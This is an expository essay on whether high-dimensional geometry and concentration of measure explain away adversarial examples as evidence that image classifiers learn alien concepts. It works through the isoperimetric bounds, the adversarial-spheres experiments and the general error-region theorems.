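# Do high-dimensional geometry and concentration of measure explain away adversarial examples as evidence about learned concepts?

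## The argument from adversarial examples to alien concepts, and the geometric reply

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes such as "panda" or "container ship". Today it is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier's answer changes or becomes wrong, while people see no relevant difference. Two research groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, first demonstrated the effect in 2013. Many researchers have since taken it as a sign that a network's concepts differ from human ones. One reply is that the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier, even one with exactly the right concepts, so their existence is not evidence about what a network has learned.

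Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly. For each colour value, they calculated whether slightly raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon".

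### Images as points in a space

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, so a 32 by 32 pixel image from CIFAR-10, a collection that many experiments use, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, the image is a point in the cube [0,1]ⁿ, called the input space, whose dimension n is 3,072. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Nearly all points in such a cube look like television static.

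Researchers measure the size of a change from x to x′ mostly in one of two ways:

- The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).
- The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is an l-infinity distance of ε = 8/255, only about 3 per cent of the brightness range. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by the full ε moves the image an l2 distance of about 1.74. This is short compared with the longest diagonal of the cube of possible images, which is √3,072, or about 55.4, and with the distance between two points picked at random in the cube, which is roughly 22.6.

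The classifier f assigns a label f(x) to every point x. The ground truth c assigns the correct label c(x), which for photographs is the label people would give. The data distribution is the probability of meeting each input in practice, which is high for photographs and practically zero for static. The error region is the set of inputs on which f and c disagree, and its probability under the data distribution is the ordinary error rate.

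### The concept-divergence argument

The inference from adversarial examples to a difference in concepts has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network that had learned the human concept of a class would give two images the same label whenever people see no relevant difference between them.
2. For almost any image there is another in which people see no relevant difference, and to which the network gives a different label.
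3. Therefore the network has not learned the human concept.

The second premise is an observation. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin changed a network's label for an image from "peacock" to "scorpion" with an alteration too small to see. They stress that they did not need to search for a suitable image, because experiments suggest that the attack works on almost any image.

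Goodfellow and colleagues concluded early on that classifiers that do excellently on test images "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail at points that are improbable under the data distribution. They supported the first premise by noting that an 8-bit file discards every difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to such differences if the classes are well separated. One version of the geometric reply amounts to denying that the classes are well separated. Goodfellow and colleagues also faulted standard training, which does not select for a function that resists these attacks, even though a deep network with enough units can represent one.

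The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) states the first premise more carefully in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He takes having a concept to mean being able to decide fairly competently what it applies to and to perform the tasks that go with it. He then argues that if networks had learned all and only human concepts, adversarial attacks would be impossible. This condition is demanding, and a network that fails it may lack some human concepts or may have all of them and some others. Concepts also come in degrees on his account, as with a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. Engineers can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which suggests that it has learned something general, and probes of image classifiers show that they rely on colours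 such as red to recognise fire engines.

A good part of that verdict rests on Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered training images slightly until a standard network assigned each one to a different class, labelled each image with that class, and trained a new network on the result. Every label in the new set looked wrong to people, yet the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The faint patterns that an attacker manipulates can therefore carry real information about an image's class, even though people do not use that information. Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, likewise suggests that networks may be detecting features that help prediction but remain inscrutable to humans. This charge differs from Goodfellow's, because a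 concept can be alien without being a façade.

In AI safety the argument often takes a more dramatic form. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the worry that people who think they have trained a machine to recognise birds have really trained it to recognise "a squiggly alien set in imagespace". In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure that set. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs that the network assigns to the class with high confidence, usually above 90 per cent. Starting from random noise, they adjusted images until a CIFAR-10 classifier reached that confidence, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spread across. By one measure, the images spread across about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of a class.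 They call this exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They attribute adversarial examples to it, since every image of a dog is close to one the network calls a "cat" if the network's "cat" set fills nearly the whole cube of possible images.

Their noise images are direct evidence of divergence, since people do not see cats in static. The comparison of dimensions is less secure, because the estimate for the human concept comes from photographs rather than from every input that people would accept as a cat. People still see a cat when faint noise is added to a cat photograph in any direction, so the set of images they accept must extend at least slightly into all 3,072 dimensions.

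The first premise also does not show that stability under small changes is sufficient for having a human concept, though it may be necessary. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers whose training had made them resistant to small attacks. They generated images on which pairs of these classifiers confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images built to set a given classifier against another, that classifier's label matched a person's choice about half the time, which is chance. The majority choice of other people matched that person's choice about 86 per cent of the time. So even if a classifier had no adversarial examples, we would still not know whether it had learned human concepts.

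### The geometric reply

The reply grants that adversarial examples exist and disputes what follows from them. It too can be set out in steps:

1. In certain high-dimensional spaces, most inputs have adversarial examples under every classifier, whatever rule the classifier follows.
2. Natural images form such a space.
3. An outcome that would occur whatever concept a classifier had learned is no evidence about which concept it has learned.
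4. Therefore the existence of adversarial examples is no evidence that a network's concepts differ from human ones.

The first premise is mathematical and assumes nothing about neural networks. It depends on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost all points lie close to any set that is not tiny. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises the consequence: if you divide a sphere, a ball or a cube into a few regions of non-negligible size, most points will have a near neighbour in a different region.

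Bastounis and colleagues give an example in which the true rule itself is vulnerable. Points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The correct label is A if a point's first coordinate is positive and B if it is negative, so the equator separates the classes. The first coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.018 for n = 3,072. Almost every point is therefore close to the equator, and a small push moves it across. A classifier that follows the true rule perfectly is as vulnerable as any other accurate one. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise describes adversarial examples that exist at zero test error, purely because of the geometry of the problem.

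Whether photographs resemble evenly spread points is an empirical question. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, the theorists Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) claim inevitability only "for certain classes of problems". Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real image classes occupy much smaller parts of the space than such theorems usually assume. Ilyas and colleagues object that engineers can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections, which would be hard to explain if geometry alone caused adversarial examples. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), too, geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

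The third premise is about evidence and does not depend on geometry. An observation E favours a hypothesis H over a rival H′ only if E is more probable given H than given H′. If adversarial examples are certain to exist whether a network has human or alien concepts, the two probabilities are equal and finding such examples favours neither hypothesis. This is sound, but it covers only what the theorems guarantee. A proof that every classifier fails somewhere within an l2 distance of 10 does not imply that a network will fail within a distance of 1.

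### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The phrase "even for correct concepts" hides an ambiguity, because researchers do not all count the same things as adversarial examples. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what they compare the new answer f(x′) with, where x′ lies within a permitted distance ε of the original x:

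- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer differs from its own earlier answer.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier's answer is wrong for the changed input.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's answer differs from the correct label of the original input.

The definitions give different results in simple cases. Suppose the original is a handwritten 3, so c(x) = 3, and that all the changes below fall within the permitted distance.

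| Change to the 3 | f(x) | f(x′) | c(x′) | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise, people still read 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Extra strokes, people now read 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | yes | no | yes |
| Extra strokes, people now read 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 | no | yes | no |
| Faint noise, people still read 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | yes | no | no |

If noise is added to the 3 and the classifier answers 8, the case is a counterpart of the panda. If extra strokes turn the 3 into an 8 and the classifier correctly changes its answer to 8, two of the definitions still count this as a failure. If the classifier still answers 3 after the strokes are added, it has missed a real change, and only the error-region definition counts this as a mistake. In the last case, noise corrects an earlier misreading, which still counts as a prediction change.

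A perfect classifier, with f = c everywhere, has no error-region adversarial examples, because these require f(x′) ≠ c(x′). It can still have prediction-change and corrupted-instance adversarial examples, which are the same thing for a perfect classifier. Diochnos and colleagues work with strings of bits and measure distance by the number of bits flipped. In a small instance of their set-up, suppose the true rule is "yes if bits 1 and 2 are both 1" and the classifier has learned exactly that. Of the four equally likely settings of the two bits, three need one flip to change the answer and one needs two, an average of 1.25. The classifier is therefore fragile under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but its robustness is infinite under the error-region definition because it makes no errors.

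The gap can also go in the other direction. If the two-bit rule is still the truth but the classifier requires 100 bits, including those two, to all be 1, then changing its answer takes about 50 flips on average, which looks like excellent robustness. But the average distance to an input it gets wrong is at most 3 flips, by a bound that Diochnos and colleagues prove.

The definitions agree when two conditions hold. If the classifier is right about the original, f(x) = c(x), then prediction change and corrupted instance coincide. If the small change preserves the correct label, c(x′) = c(x), which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, then corrupted instance and error region coincide. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that accurate image classifiers nearly always meet both conditions under small changes, so the choice of definition seldom matters in practice. Exceptions include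 pictures made to confuse people who see them only briefly, for which "I do not know" would be a reasonable answer.

The choice matters a great deal for the geometric reply. Suppose that f = c everywhere and that truth proximity holds around x. Then f(x′) = c(x′) = c(x) = f(x), and x has no adversarial example under any of the three definitions. A theorem can therefore give a perfect classifier adversarial examples only around inputs where truth proximity fails, such as those beside the equator of the sphere, where the correct label changes between nearby points. In the panda example, nobody sees a gibbon in the altered picture, so the correct label stays the same and GoogLeNet's answer is an error. This means f and c differ at that point, and no fact about geometry can remove the difference.

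But every practical image classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary test images, so we already knew that f and c differ somewhere. The concept-divergence argument needs adversarial examples to reveal a larger or stranger difference than those mistakes do. Geometry can still be used against that claim if almost every input must lie close to an error, even for a classifier that agrees with people on 99 per cent of inputs.

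## How volume concentrates in high dimensions

Whether almost every input must lie close to an error depends on where most of the volume of a high-dimensional space lies. The sphere is the easiest space to start with because it looks the same from every point on it.

### Nearly all points lie near any equator

The unit sphere in n dimensions consists of the points with x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ² = 1. Suppose we pick one of these points at random, with regions of equal area equally likely. By symmetry, the n squares all have the same average, and they add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. A typical coordinate is therefore about 1/√n in size, as in the earlier example with two classes. We call x₁ the height above the equator, so the poles are at heights 1 and −1.

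An average alone does not rule out a large minority of exceptions. Bastounis and colleagues bound the share of exceptions with Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Applied to x₁² with k = √n, the inequality implies that at most 1.8 per cent of points are more than 0.134 from the equator when n = 3,072. This bound is very crude because it uses only the average, and the true share is below 1 in 10 trillion.

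The share is so small because the area of the sphere's slices shrinks quickly away from the equator. The slice at height h is itself a sphere with one dimension fewer and radius √(1 − h²). At h = 0.1 the radius is 0.995, only half a per cent less than at the equator. But the area of a slice is proportional to its radius raised to the power n − 2, which is 3,070 here, so the slice at h = 0.1 has only about 2 ten-millionths of the area of the slice at the equator.

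Any direction can serve as the pole, so whichever equator you choose, nearly all points lie near it, as Ledoux (2001) points out in *The Concentration of Measure Phenomenon*. Each equator has a few exceptions, including its own poles, and these differ from one equator to another. Two random points are therefore almost always nearly at right angles as seen from the centre. If you take one as the pole, the other lies near its equator, at a straight-line distance of about √2, or 1.41.

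### The isoperimetric inequality

A classifier's boundary may have any shape, not just that of an equator, and the isoperimetric inequality covers all of them. In the plane, the inequality is the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. On the sphere, the shape with the smallest boundary for a given volume is a cap, which is the set of all points within some distance of a chosen point. A set with a small boundary gains little volume when it expands slightly, and among sets of equal volume, caps gain the least for larger expansions too.

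The epsilon-expansion of a set A, written A_ε, contains every point within distance ε of A. A cap that covers half the sphere is a half-sphere. So if A covers at least half the sphere, A_ε is at least as large as the epsilon-expansion of a half-sphere, however contorted A is. Shafahi and colleagues combine this with an estimate of how fast a half-sphere grows. The share of the sphere that A_ε misses is at most

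√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Distance here runs along the surface. Straight-line distances are slightly shorter, so the bound holds for them as well.

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.3 in 10 million. Any set that covers half the sphere therefore comes within 0.1 of almost every point, even though two random points are typically about 1.41 apart. For a half-sphere, the actual share of points farther than 0.1 away is even smaller, about 1 in 70 million.

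The constant √(π/8) comes from a 1986 book by Vitali Milman and Gideon Schechtman. *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek, 2024) quotes the book's bound with n − 2 in the exponent, where Shafahi and colleagues have n − 1. The discrepancy is harmless because Aubrun and colleagues prove the stronger bound ½ exp(−nε²/2) for every n above 2.

Sets much smaller than half the sphere also grow rapidly when expanded. By the isoperimetric inequality, a set that covers 1 per cent of the sphere grows at least as fast as a cap of the same size. In 3,072 dimensions, the edge of that cap is only 0.042 from the equator, so expanding the set by 0.042 covers at least half the sphere, and expanding it by 0.084 covers at least 99 per cent. A set that covers only one millionth of the sphere grows to at least half after an expansion of 0.086. The theorems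 about classifiers that make a few errors depend on this growth.

### The concentration function

To compare the sphere with other spaces, mathematicians use the concentration function:

α(ε) = the largest possible value of 1 − μ(A_ε), over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ ½.

Here μ(A) is the probability that a random point lies in A, and α(ε) is the largest probability that can remain outside a set of probability at least one half after the set expands to include every point within distance ε of it. On the sphere, a half-sphere leaves the most probability outside. Concentration of measure means that α(ε) falls towards zero very quickly as ε grows. The function depends on the space, the probability distribution over it and how distance is measured, and changing any of these can destroy the effect.

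Concentration can be described equivalently in terms of functions. Suppose a function on the sphere never changes by more than the distance you move. Aubrun and colleagues show that it differs from its median by more than t with probability at most exp(−nt²/2). For n = 3,072 and t = 0.05, this bound is about 2 per cent. The function could vary by as much as π between opposite poles, yet it lies within 0.05 of its median at no fewer than about 98 per cent of points. Ledoux describes such functions as almost constant on almost all of the space.

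### From the sphere to the cube

Images lie in a cube, which has no simple counterpart of the half-sphere. Shafahi and colleagues explain that the slowest-growing shape in a cube, if there is one, depends on both its volume and ε. They avoid this problem by starting from the Gaussian distribution, in which each of the n coordinates is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slowest-growing sets there are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat plane. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a draw from the bell curve is below z. If a set has half the Gaussian probability, expanding it by ε raises its probability to at least Φ(ε), whatever the dimension.

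The next step turns Gaussian points into points of the cube:

1. Replace each coordinate z of a Gaussian point with Φ(z). The result is a uniformly random point in the cube.
2. The curve Φ is nowhere steeper than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the replacement shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 of its former length.
3. An expansion by √(2π)·ε in the Gaussian space therefore ends up inside an expansion by ε in the cube.
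4. So a set that fills half the cube fills at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of it after an expansion by ε.

A standard estimate for the tail of the bell curve then shows that the expansion misses at most

exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

of the cube, with ε measured as l2 distance.

The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat this as a typographical error and give the version with π, which also follows from step 4. Ledoux's book also has π. The error seems to come from the appendix, where the estimate for the tail of the bell curve is missing a factor of ½ in the exponent.

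The version with 2π is false. One counterexample is the half of the cube that contains all images whose average brightness is below mid-grey. In 3,072 dimensions, its expansion by 1.5 misses at least 10 points in 100 million, but the formula with 2π allows fewer than 8.

With the correct formula, expanding any set that fills half the cube by ε = 1 covers at least 99.3 per cent of the cube. This is a short distance, since random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart. A step of length 1 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by about 4.6 of the 255 grey levels. Expanding the below-mid-grey set by 1 covers more than this minimum, missing only about 3 points in 10,000. Nearly all random points in the cube have almost the same average brightness, so few of them are far from the boundary.

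The guarantee is much weaker for l-infinity distance. For the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, the same method guarantees only that a set filling half the cube expands to fill 53.1 per cent of it. No proof could improve this noticeably, because the half of the cube in which the first value is at most 0.5 expands only to the points where that value is at most 0.531. The below-mid-grey set, by contrast, expands to cover all but about 1 point in a billion, because every value can rise by 8/255 at once. How much a set expands under l-infinity distance therefore depends heavily on the shape of its boundary as well as its volume.

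### What changes with the number of dimensions

The effect is weak when n is small. The sphere column below gives the true share of the sphere left uncovered when a half-sphere is expanded by 0.1. The cube columns show how large a step of l2 length 1 is in each dimension.

| n | Sphere: share missed at ε = 0.1 | Cube: distance between random points | Cube: grey levels per value for a step of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
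| 20 | 33% | 1.8 | 57 |
| 784 (28 × 28, grey) | 0.3% | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| 3,072 (32 × 32, colour) | 1 in 70 million | 22.6 | 4.6 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | practically 0 | 158 | 0.7 |

In 20 dimensions, expanding the half-sphere by ε = 0.1 leaves a third of the sphere uncovered, and it must expand by about 0.53 to cover 99 per cent. The formula for the cube does not depend on n, so a step of 1 reaches 99.3 per cent of the cube in 20 dimensions too. But that step is more than half the distance between two random points, and it changes each value by 57 grey levels on average, which anyone would notice. As n grows, the same step becomes small compared with the distance between random points.

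### Which spaces concentrate

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) lists many spaces with this property. Besides the sphere, the Gaussian distribution and the cube, they include the solid ball, the rotations of n-dimensional space, the permutations of n objects, and every product space, whose points are lists of n entries drawn independently at random. Distance in a product space is Hamming distance, the number of entries in which two lists differ. If a set has probability p, the lists more than b entries away from it have total probability at most exp(−b²/n)/p.

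The spaces use different units, so their values of ε are hard to compare directly. The next table gives, for each space with n = 3,072, an expansion large enough that any set with half the probability grows to cover at least 99 per cent.

| Space | Distance | Between two random points | Enough to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | straight line | 1.41 | 0.042 |
| Gaussian | straight line | 78 | 2.3 |
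| Cube | straight line | 22.6 | 0.93 |
| Strings of random bits | bits that differ | 1,536 | 85 |
| Any product space | entries that differ | up to 3,072 | 128 |

In the first four spaces, the expansion is between 3 and 6 per cent of the distance between random points. The last row also applies to the cube if distance is the number of pixel values changed, regardless of how much each one changes. For any given half of the cube, changing 128 of the 3,072 values is then enough to reach it from 99 per cent of the cube.

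Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that natural examples of such spaces seem more likely to concentrate than not. But high dimension alone does not guarantee concentration. Suppose every image is a single uniform shade of grey, with all shades equally likely. Each image still has 3,072 values, but all the images lie on the long diagonal of the cube, which is 55.4 long. Expanding the darker half by 1 reaches only 51.8 per cent of the images. Two tight clusters with a wide gap between them are a clearer counterexample, since expanding one cluster by ε reaches none of the other until ε is as wide as the gap. In both cases the points fill almost none of the cube.

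### Chosen steps and random steps

Concentration guarantees that a short step across a boundary exists, but most steps of the same length do not cross it. Suppose an image lies at a distance d from a flat boundary. The shortest step across is perpendicular to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is nearly always within two degrees of perpendicular to that shortest step, so a random step runs almost parallel to the boundary. A random step of length s typically moves the image only about s/√3,072, or s/55, toward or away from the boundary. It must therefore be roughly 55d long to have a reasonable chance of crossing.

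The same √n factor appears in a classifier that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If an attacker shifts every value by a tiny amount in whichever direction raises the total, the effects add up and the total changes in proportion to n. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the total changes only in proportion to √n. Fawzi (2015) proves in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that linear classifiers tolerate random noise larger than the worst-case change by a factor proportional to √n. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers.

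Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculate how rarely random noise crosses a flat boundary. If the noise is a random point in a ball of radius δ around the image, the probability of crossing is at most

½ · (1 − d²/δ²)^(n/2).

With n = 3,072 and noise up to twice the distance to the boundary, the probability is less than 1 in 10¹⁹². With noise up to ten times the distance, it is about 1 in 10 million.

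They also tested networks trained to tell apart two CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, with a separate network for each pair. A typical network classified 95.8 per cent of test images correctly, and a search found an adversarial example for about 90 per cent of them. For each vulnerable image, they then tried 2,000 random changes, each no larger than a set multiple of the smallest adversarial change they had found. With a limit of twice that size, at least one of the 2,000 changed the network's answer for 0.17 per cent of the images. This rose to 2.6 per cent at five times the size and 41 per cent at ten times. For a standard network that sorts 224 by 224 pixel photographs into 1,000 classes, it was only 2.5 per cent at ten times the size.

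With a flat boundary, the formula gives a success rate of at most about 0.02 per cent of images for 2,000 attempts at ten times the distance, far below the 41 per cent. Real boundaries are curved, which may explain part of the gap. The search may also have missed the shortest path across the boundary. If the true distances were about 60 per cent of the measured ones, that alone could produce a figure near 41 per cent. The flat-boundary model explains why random noise is so much less effective than a search, but its exact probabilities do not apply to trained networks.

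Random steps are also more effective when typical points lie extremely close to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which the typical distance shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the chance that noise crosses the boundary stays above a fixed level. The equator of a sphere is another example. A random step of length 0.1 from a random point crosses the equator about 3 per cent of the time, however large n is, because some points are almost on it. A well-chosen step of the same length crosses it from all but about 3 points in 100 million.

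Ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise seldom reveal the errors that a search finds, because they are not aimed at a boundary. Random noise is also not much use as a defence. When Sutton and colleagues added strong noise to the training images, the networks lost much of their accuracy and remained almost as vulnerable to attack.

A network can classify an image correctly under heavy random noise and then fail after a change too faint to see. A flat boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions produces this contrast whether or not the boundary is in the right place, so the contrast is not evidence that the network's concept is alien. This geometry does not explain why the boundary passes so close to ordinary photographs.

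## Theorems for classifiers that make some errors

Several theorems from 2018 and 2019 offer an explanation of why mistakes lie so close to ordinary inputs. If a classifier gets some inputs wrong and concentration of measure holds for the data, expanding the error region slightly makes it cover almost all inputs, so most inputs lie near a mistake.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (earlier titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on a task with a known correct answer. The classifier is given a point in 500 dimensions and has to tell which of two spheres around the origin it lies on, one with radius 1 or one with radius 1.3. The point is equally likely to be on either sphere and in any direction from the origin.

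Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and trained on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere.

Next they searched for mistakes deliberately. The search starts at a random point and takes small steps that increase the network's loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. After each step, it rescales the point to its original length. The point therefore stays on its sphere and keeps its correct label, so any wrong answer is a genuine error.

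The search found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

These errors are very hard to find by chance. On a random two-dimensional slice, the network's boundary was almost a circle midway between the spheres. On a slice through two of the worst errors, the network assigned every point of the outer sphere to the inner sphere.

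With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, although it may have missed some. The average distance to an error settled at about 0.7 with 100 dimensions and about 0.18 with 500.

### The task has a correct and robust solution

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) gives a simple rule that classifies every point on both spheres correctly by comparing the point's distance from the origin with 1.15. A point has to move by at least 0.15 before the rule changes its answer, and by at least 0.3 to reach the other sphere.

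The figure of 0.15 is not comparable to the network's 0.18. The perfect rule changes its answer only between the spheres, where no data occur, whereas the network gives wrong answers on the spheres themselves.

A trained network can also find a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues built a simpler "quadratic" network, which rotates the input, squares each of the 500 resulting coordinates zᵢ, and compares a weighted sum with 1:

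α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1 means "outer sphere".

This network is perfect if and only if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a continuous supply of new points, all 500 coefficients fell within this range and the network had no adversarial examples on the spheres.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a nearly perfect and robust classifier in a different way, using only the distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. If you link every pair of points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41, nearly all the inner points are linked to each other and the outer points remain isolated.

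The spheres theorem by Gilmer and colleagues covers only classifiers that make errors. Some descriptions obscure this. Mahloujifar and colleagues, for example, write that Gilmer's group proved such problems hard to learn robustly. Bastounis and colleagues correctly describe the theorem as a result about models that misclassify a small constant fraction of a sphere.

### How the error rate limits the distance

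Let m be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. Of all error regions of that size, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point on the sphere. In high dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, which determines where the edge of the cap lies. For small m, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

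Φ⁻¹(1 − m) / √n.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99 per cent of draws from the bell curve are below 2.33.

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million limits it to about 0.21. The gap between the spheres is 0.3. For the nearest error to be that far away on average, the classifier could misclassify at most about 1 point in 100 billion. If the error rate is zero, the formula sets no limit.

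Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks. The networks covered three designs, from the quadratic network to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, and five training set sizes. When a network made enough errors for them to be counted, the average distance to its nearest error was close to the maximum the theorem allows. For those networks, the error rate almost completely explains how near the errors are.

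The very accurate two-layer network fits less well. A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about 3 points in 100,000, but this network's error rate was very probably below 3 in 10 million. An error region that small could have been at least 0.22 away on average. The network's errors are therefore closer than its error rate requires, so the shape of the error region matters too.

The theorem also assumes that the points are spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a similar result for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed an error region that contained 1 per cent of the digits but was, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. A standard network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors only 1.3 away. So the error rate and the geometry of the digits do not by themselves force errors to be that close.

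### A wrong rule can be almost always right

When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on only a million points, it again made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were outside the correct range. The paper's main text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

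The network succeeds because a random point's length is spread almost evenly over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. If half of the coefficients were 0.5 and the other half 1.1, every one would be wrong, but their average of 0.8 would be near the middle of the correct range. This network would misclassify fewer than one random point in 10³⁰, but a typical point on the inner sphere would be only about 0.36 from a point it misclassifies.

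A classifier can even ignore most of the input and still make very few errors. In 2,000 dimensions, it could add up only 760 of the squared coordinates and compare the sum with a well-chosen threshold. Gilmer and colleagues put the error rate of such a rule at about 10⁻¹⁴. A direct calculation gives roughly 10⁻¹⁰, which is still far too low for an ordinary test to detect.

Ordinary training does not reliably preserve a correct rule either. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with all its coefficients correct and then trained it. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. The training objective rewards higher confidence on typical points, even if this creates errors at rare ones.

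The quadratic network matters for the geometric reply because it shows that a tiny error rate does not guarantee that a classifier has essentially the right concept. The network has the concept if that means giving the right answer in nearly all cases that occur, but not if it means following a rule that treats every direction alike, as length does. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* gives a related example of a classifier that scores perfectly on a large sample from the spheres but drops to chance when the distribution of the points changes.

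### The general theorem

Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the argument from the sphere to every space that concentrates. They count adversarial examples by the error-region definition, so the inputs that an attacker can push into an error with a change of size b are exactly the b-expansion of the error region. Their proof uses the concentration function α and has two steps:

1. Choose a distance b₁ for which α(b₁) is smaller than the error rate m. Then more than half of all inputs are within b₁ of an error. To see why, suppose that at least half were farther away. Expanding this set by b₁ would cover more than 1 − m of the space, so it would have to reach some error. That error would then be within b₁ of an input that is supposedly farther than b₁ from every error, which is a contradiction.
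2. The inputs within b₁ of an error now make up at least half of the space. By the definition of α, expanding this set by a further distance b₂ leaves out at most a share α(b₂).

All but a share α(b₂) of inputs are therefore within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The theorem gives explicit distances for normal Lévy families, named after the mathematician Paul Lévy. These are families of spaces, one for each n, in which α(b) is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂. The sphere, the cube and product spaces all qualify if you scale distances so that the whole space has a width of about 1. All but a share γ of inputs are then within

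(√ln(k₁/m) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂n)

of an error. For fixed m and γ, this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also state the same result in different units, as a perturbation of order √n. Under Hamming distance, the distance between random inputs typically grows in proportion to n, while the distance to an error grows in proportion to √n, so the distance to an error still becomes small by comparison.

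In a product space with 3,072 entries, if a classifier has an error rate of 1 per cent, changing 169 entries is enough to reach an error from at least 99 per cent of inputs. If the error rate is one in a million, 238 changes are enough. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 therefore raises the guaranteed number of changes by only about 40 per cent. With 100 times as many entries and an error rate of 1 per cent, about 1,700 changes are enough, which is 0.55 per cent of the entries instead of 5.5 per cent.

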